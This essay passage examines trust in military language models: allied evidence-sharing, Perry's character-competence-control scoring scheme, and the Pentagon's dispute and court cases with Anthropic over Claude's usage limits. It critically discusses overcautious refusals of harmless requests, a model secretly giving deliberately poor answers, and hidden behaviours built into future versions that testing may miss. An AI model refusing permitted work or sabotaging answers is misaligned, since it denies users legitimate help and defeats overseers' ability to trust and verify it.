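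Sharing evidence would help, but allies often can't see each other's evidence. At a 2024 conference panel, published as AFA's *The AI Passport* (2024), Air Commodore Nikki Thomas, the British air attaché in Washington, said she had seen British documents become "NOFORN", the US marking for material that no foreigner may read. She could then no longer open papers she had probably written herself. Thomas suggested starting with something more basic than AI, such as stopping a firewall from blocking her video calls.

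The panel's moderator, General David Goldfein, a former head of the US Air Force, had seen the same problem from within the service that was restricting the documents. The youngest airman under his command could restrict a document with one click, but undoing it often took someone very senior. His headquarters moved the strictest marking to the second page of the menu so that people would have to think before choosing it. This simple fix suggests that allies sometimes lack information because of a default setting, not because anyone decided to distrust them.

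The DASH trials avoided the problem by using unclassified stand-ins for real data. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron helped run them, told Henley that the low classification was deliberate, so that allies could take part. Allies did take part, but because of the stand-ins, the trials offer little evidence of how they would fare with the real system. In a war, the tool would draw on classified performance figures for American missiles and jammers. A Canadian officer might then see a recommendation without the numbers behind it, and would have to either accept it without checking them or reject it.

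Test results from one country are also hard to reuse in another. JSP 936 requires Britain to keep evaluating a system throughout its life, so a single American certificate wouldn't be enough even if British officials could read the whole file. They would need new results after each update, and they would want tests with British operators, because people trained on different aircraft and procedures may use the same tool differently. Ohlund warned that language models may not have learned military jargon and acronyms. Each ally has its own, so a model that interprets American abbreviations correctly might misinterpret British ones.

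Thomas argued that allies have to trust evidence from everybody or they will be left behind. This is largely right, since four countries that each repeated every test would spend years approving software that had changed in the meantime. But a country can accept an ally's evidence and still reach its own verdict. The US could share its test scenarios and raw results, and Britain could add cases with British crews, weapons and legal limits, then apply its own threshold. AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has also run trials with an "AI officer" who supervises the algorithms' decisions. In a combined headquarters, the partners would still have to agree on whose officer that is, and whether a British one could stop a plan that an American commander had approved.

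## Whose values a military language model should follow

Britain, Canada and the United States can each judge a machine by values they wrote themselves, but a language model already has values that a private company trained into it. In March 2026, the US Air Force's Air University Press published an officer's scheme for scoring such models on character as well as competence. The same month, the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its model, Claude.

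### Scoring a model like a lieutenant

Perry (2026), who spent most of his career flying special operations aircraft, suggests in *Trust but Verify* that commanders assess language models as they would junior lieutenants. He judges a model by its character, competence and control. Character is how well its answers fit military ethics and objectives. Competence is how accurate its answers are, including when the input is messy or unfamiliar. Control is whether people can understand the model, trace what it did and overrule it.

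He relied on TrustLLM, a 2024 collection of tests, to compare 13 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Newer models have long since replaced all of them, so the results are outdated, but an army could apply the same scheme to current models.

| Part of the scheme | What the tests ask | Weight of each test |
|---|---|---|
| Character: ethics | Does the model judge right and wrong as people do, and recognise emotions? | 1.0 to 1.4 |
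| Character: fairness | Does it stereotype or disparage groups of people? | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Character: safety | Does it resist tricks to get round its rules ("jailbreaks") and refuse misuse, but still answer harmless requests? | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Competence: truthfulness | Does it know the facts, avoid inventing them and resist telling users what they want to hear? | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Competence: robustness | Does it cope with typing errors and unfamiliar material? | 1.3 to 1.4 |
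| Competence: privacy | Does it keep private information to itself? | 0.8 |
| Control | No usable test exists yet for transparency or accountability | 1.3 |

Perry gives the most weight to factual accuracy, because a model that is confidently wrong could mislead a whole campaign. He gives the least weight to privacy, because secure networks already protect military data.

The character scores are the weakest part. Perry gives the most weight among them to a test called ETHICS because, he argues, a model advising on drone strikes must grasp principles such as proportionality. But ETHICS only requires a model to judge whether the act in a short scenario is "wrong" or "not wrong", and Perry admits that such tests don't closely match the principles that guide US forces. A model could do very well on ETHICS and know little about the law of war. Perry also describes ETHICS as a test of implicit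 ethics in his text but lists it under explicit ethics in his weights, so it's hard to know what he means when he faults ChatGPT on implicit ethics and GPT-4 on explicit ethics.

### What the weights change

Perry never calculated a weighted total for any model. The tests use different scales, so he compared how the models did on each one and paid more attention to the tests with more weight. The table below shows how a full calculation could work, with invented scores out of 100 for two models on five of his tests.

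| | Perry's weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 1.5 | 90 | 75 |
| Avoiding invented facts | 1.4 | 80 | 75 |
| ETHICS | 1.4 | 60 | 80 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 1.2 | 60 | 95 |
| Answering harmless requests | 1.1 | 90 | 60 |
| Average with Perry's weights | | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| Average with equal weights | | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| Average if harmless requests count double | | 78.1 | 74.7 |
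| Average without the jailbreak test | | 79.6 | 73.2 |

Model A's weighted scores add up to 502, and dividing by the total weight of 6.6 gives 76.1. Model B wins narrowly, and it still wins if every test counts equally. Perry's weights make little difference because even the heaviest is less than twice the lightest. But an army could reasonably count needless refusals double, or drop the jailbreak test because only trained staff will use the model, and either choice would make Model A win.

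The number of tests matters too. Perry's full comparison includes six privacy tests weighted 0.8 each, for a total of 4.8, while the weights of the four safety tests total only 4.4. A simple weighted sum would therefore give privacy more influence than safety, although Perry considers privacy less important.

Of the real models, Perry ranks those from OpenAI and Meta highest. He says the models that did best on the most heavily weighted tests also tended to do well on the others. If so, moderate changes to the weights would probably leave the same models near the top. The exception is Mistral's model, which came second on one of the knowledge tests but did badly on nearly everything else. It would appeal only to a buyer who cared about almost nothing but knowledge. Changing the weights can't help a commander who cares most about control, because Perry had no control scores for any model.

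### When a refusal shows character

Perry doubts an army should want everything civilians call safety. Developers train public chatbots to refuse questions about malware, explosives and deception. But military cyber defenders have to understand malware, bomb-disposal teams have to understand explosives, and psychological operations may involve lawful deception. He also cites research in which Llama 2 refused many harmless prompts.

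The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The court found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even careless, though government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly as a reason to distrust the company.

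Despite these doubts, Perry counts refusals in a model's favor in several parts of his scheme. He treats them as a sign of good character under fairness and safety and as a sign of competence under privacy, and he suggests them as a rough measure of accountability. A model that refused every request would do very well on these measures, and only the tests of knowledge and needless refusal would show that it was useless.

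When a soldier refuses an unlawful order, people take it as evidence of character because the soldier understood the order, objected openly and may suffer for it. A model may refuse only because a prompt contains the word "explosive". A better test would use pairs of requests on the same subject, such as a disposal team asking how a fuse works and someone asking how to hide the same fuse in a market. A model that answered the first and refused the second would show something closer to judgement. A bomber could still claim to be on a disposal team, and the model would have no way to check, so the army would also have to control who can use the model.

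Perry argues that an overcautious model is safer than a reckless one because a human can override it. That is true of a cautious recommendation, but an officer can't override a missing answer. The staff would have to do the work themselves or find another tool, and they may not have time. If the model refuses openly, they at least know they have to. It would be worse if a model seemed to comply but gave a deliberately poor answer. According to Lawfare, fear of undisclosed limits like this was part of the government's case against Anthropic.

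### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

The Pentagon and Anthropic worked well together before they fell out. According to the California court, US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, while the two sides were discussing a new platform for Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

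Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating for the Pentagon. Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI can do things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

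Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

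Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. Both men allowed the military about six months to phase Claude out, so the Pentagon planned to keep relying on a product whose maker it said it couldn't trust. The war with Iran began just after Trump's order, and the Maven targeting system reportedly used Claude in it.

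### What the company could still change

Michael gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. Whether Anthropic could do that depends on how the government version of Claude works, and the government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence on this.

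| What Anthropic supplies | What it does | Anthropic's power after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model | Answers or refuses requests according to its training | None. Anthropic can't reach the model, alter it or shut it down |
| Monitoring software | Gives prompts a risk score but can't block them | None. Anthropic can't see the scores |
| New versions | Replace the old model completely | Anthropic trains each one, but the Pentagon and cloud companies test it before approving it |
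| Contract terms | Forbid two uses | Anthropic can't see the prompts or enforce the terms technically |

If an officer had asked Claude for help with something the contract banned, the contract would not have stopped Claude from answering. Claude might still have refused because of its training, but the training and the contract were separate, so rewriting the contract to allow all lawful uses would not have changed the model.

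The government eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that the company might secretly build its own moral views into a future version of its model. Testing makes this less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. If a hidden behaviour appears in one out of every 100,000 prompts, a test with 10,000 random prompts would miss it about 90% of the time.

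That is a problem with models from every developer. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, wrote that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining difference was "trust", meaning trust in Anthropic.

A buyer can easily trust a developer and its system to different degrees. Hegseth admired Claude but distrusted Anthropic. A buyer could also trust a company completely and still find its model too unreliable for targeting. If the Pentagon has tested the installed version of a model thoroughly, its opinion of the developer matters mainly for the next version and for anything the tests missed.

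Anthropic's open refusal is also weak evidence that it would secretly sabotage a model, because a company planning to do so would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. A company with strong moral objections to a lawful use does have a motive to interfere that an indifferent supplier lacks. But signing would not remove that motive, and the government said in a court filing that the risk existed regardless of its contractual rights. If so, the contract the government demanded could not have addressed this fear.

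### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had sent Anthropic two letters under two different laws, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic challenged one designation before Lin in California and the other, made under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

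Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the law it relied on, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but it could not blacklist Anthropic on these grounds. She rejected Anthropic's claim about the separation of powers.

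Lin thought the government's conduct showed that it didn't really fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would treat Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later, officials discussed working with the company on its newer model, Mythos. Hegseth's threat is weaker evidence than Lin suggests, because a product can be essential and its supplier still unreliable. Michael's email is much harder to explain if he believed Anthropic was hostile.

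The Washington court, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

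On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a security risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Clearinghouse adds that Katsas considered it the defence secretary's job to weigh the risks of new technology, and found that Hegseth had broken neither the 2018 law nor the Constitution.

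The judges' remarks at the May hearing give some idea of how they saw the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as worrying that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice, called the designation "a spectacular overreach", and later dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, but that would support the majority, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

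The rulings concern different laws, so one designation could be lawful even if the other was not. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution, and they seem to disagree about whether a supplier must be hostile to count as a risk. Lin and Henderson looked for signs of malice. Katsas and Rao, judging by their remarks in May, may have thought it was enough that nobody can fully predict how the model will behave. That is a sensible worry for a buyer, but it applies to every language model, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only this company's. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is trustworthy enough for military work.

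On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In mid-November the case was still open and the September ruling stood. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

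### Lawful orders and a developer's limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander who builds a plan around a tool has to know that it will carry out a lawful order. This argument doesn't depend on the claim about sabotage. If five suppliers each attached two exceptions to their products, a staff combining those products would have to check ten exceptions, perhaps during a battle. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's permission, but Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

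Another argument is democratic, since voters can remove the officials who decide how a country fights but not a company's executives. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, agrees that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But in its view, a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

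Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows where its product fails. An aircraft manufacturer can set a maximum load without taking command of the air force, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company. Perry's paper also offers some support. He writes that a model's creators should be responsible for its unexpected decisions until policy settles who is. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that commanders can't hand their responsibility to a machine. But if creators are to be held responsible, they have a fair claim to set some limits.

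The comparison with a maximum load fits the ban on autonomous weapons much better than the ban on surveillance. The weapons ban is mostly about reliability, so the two sides could have agreed on a test and let the ban lapse once a model passed it. The Pentagon's own policy already requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite that policy whenever it likes, while changing a contract requires Anthropic's consent.

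Better technology wouldn't settle the argument over surveillance, because a model that was perfect at surveillance might worry Anthropic even more. The company was objecting to something the law may allow. The Pentagon can fairly argue that Congress should fix a bad law, and it is also fair for Anthropic to reply that it doesn't have to sell its product for surveillance in the meantime. If they can't agree, the obvious solution is for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Lin thought the Pentagon was free to do this, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

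A model from a different supplier would also have values trained into it, and "all lawful uses" barely specifies what those values should be. The system that planned the convoy's route had two lawful options, past the market or around the town. A language model in its place would recommend one of them. Unless the army has specified how to weigh the people in the market against the surrounded soldiers, and tested whether the model does so, the recommendation will depend on how the developer happened to train it.
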